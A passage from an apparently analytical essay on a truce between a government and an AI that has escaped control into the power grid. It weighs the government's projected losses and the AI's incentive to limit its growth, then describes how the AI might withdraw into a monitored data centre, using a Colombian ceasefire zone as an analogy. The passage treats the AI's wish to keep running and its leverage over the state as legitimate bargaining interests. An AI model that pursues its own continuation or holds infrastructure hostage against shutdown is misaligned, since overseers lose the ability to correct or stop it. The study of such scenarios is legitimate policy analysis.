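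An AI that did not grow would have less reason to fear that the government would break the truce. If the harm stayed at 2 a year, waiting five years and then attacking would bring the government's total losses to about 18, only slightly less than the 20 from permanent toleration. That difference might be too small to make the government attack. An AI that only needed to keep running would therefore have its own reason to accept a limit on its growth and to help governments verify it.

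The two sides might also agree on how the truce would end. The AI could withdraw from the power grid in stages and move into a single monitored data centre, where the government would guarantee it electricity and computing power. It would then have no protection except the government's promise. That promise would be easier to believe if keeping it required very little of the government, and if people wanted later AI systems to trust them. But a later government might see the data centre as an unnecessary danger. In Colombia, a new president ordered a monitored zone to close only a few months after the Comandos de Frontera had gathered their fighters there.
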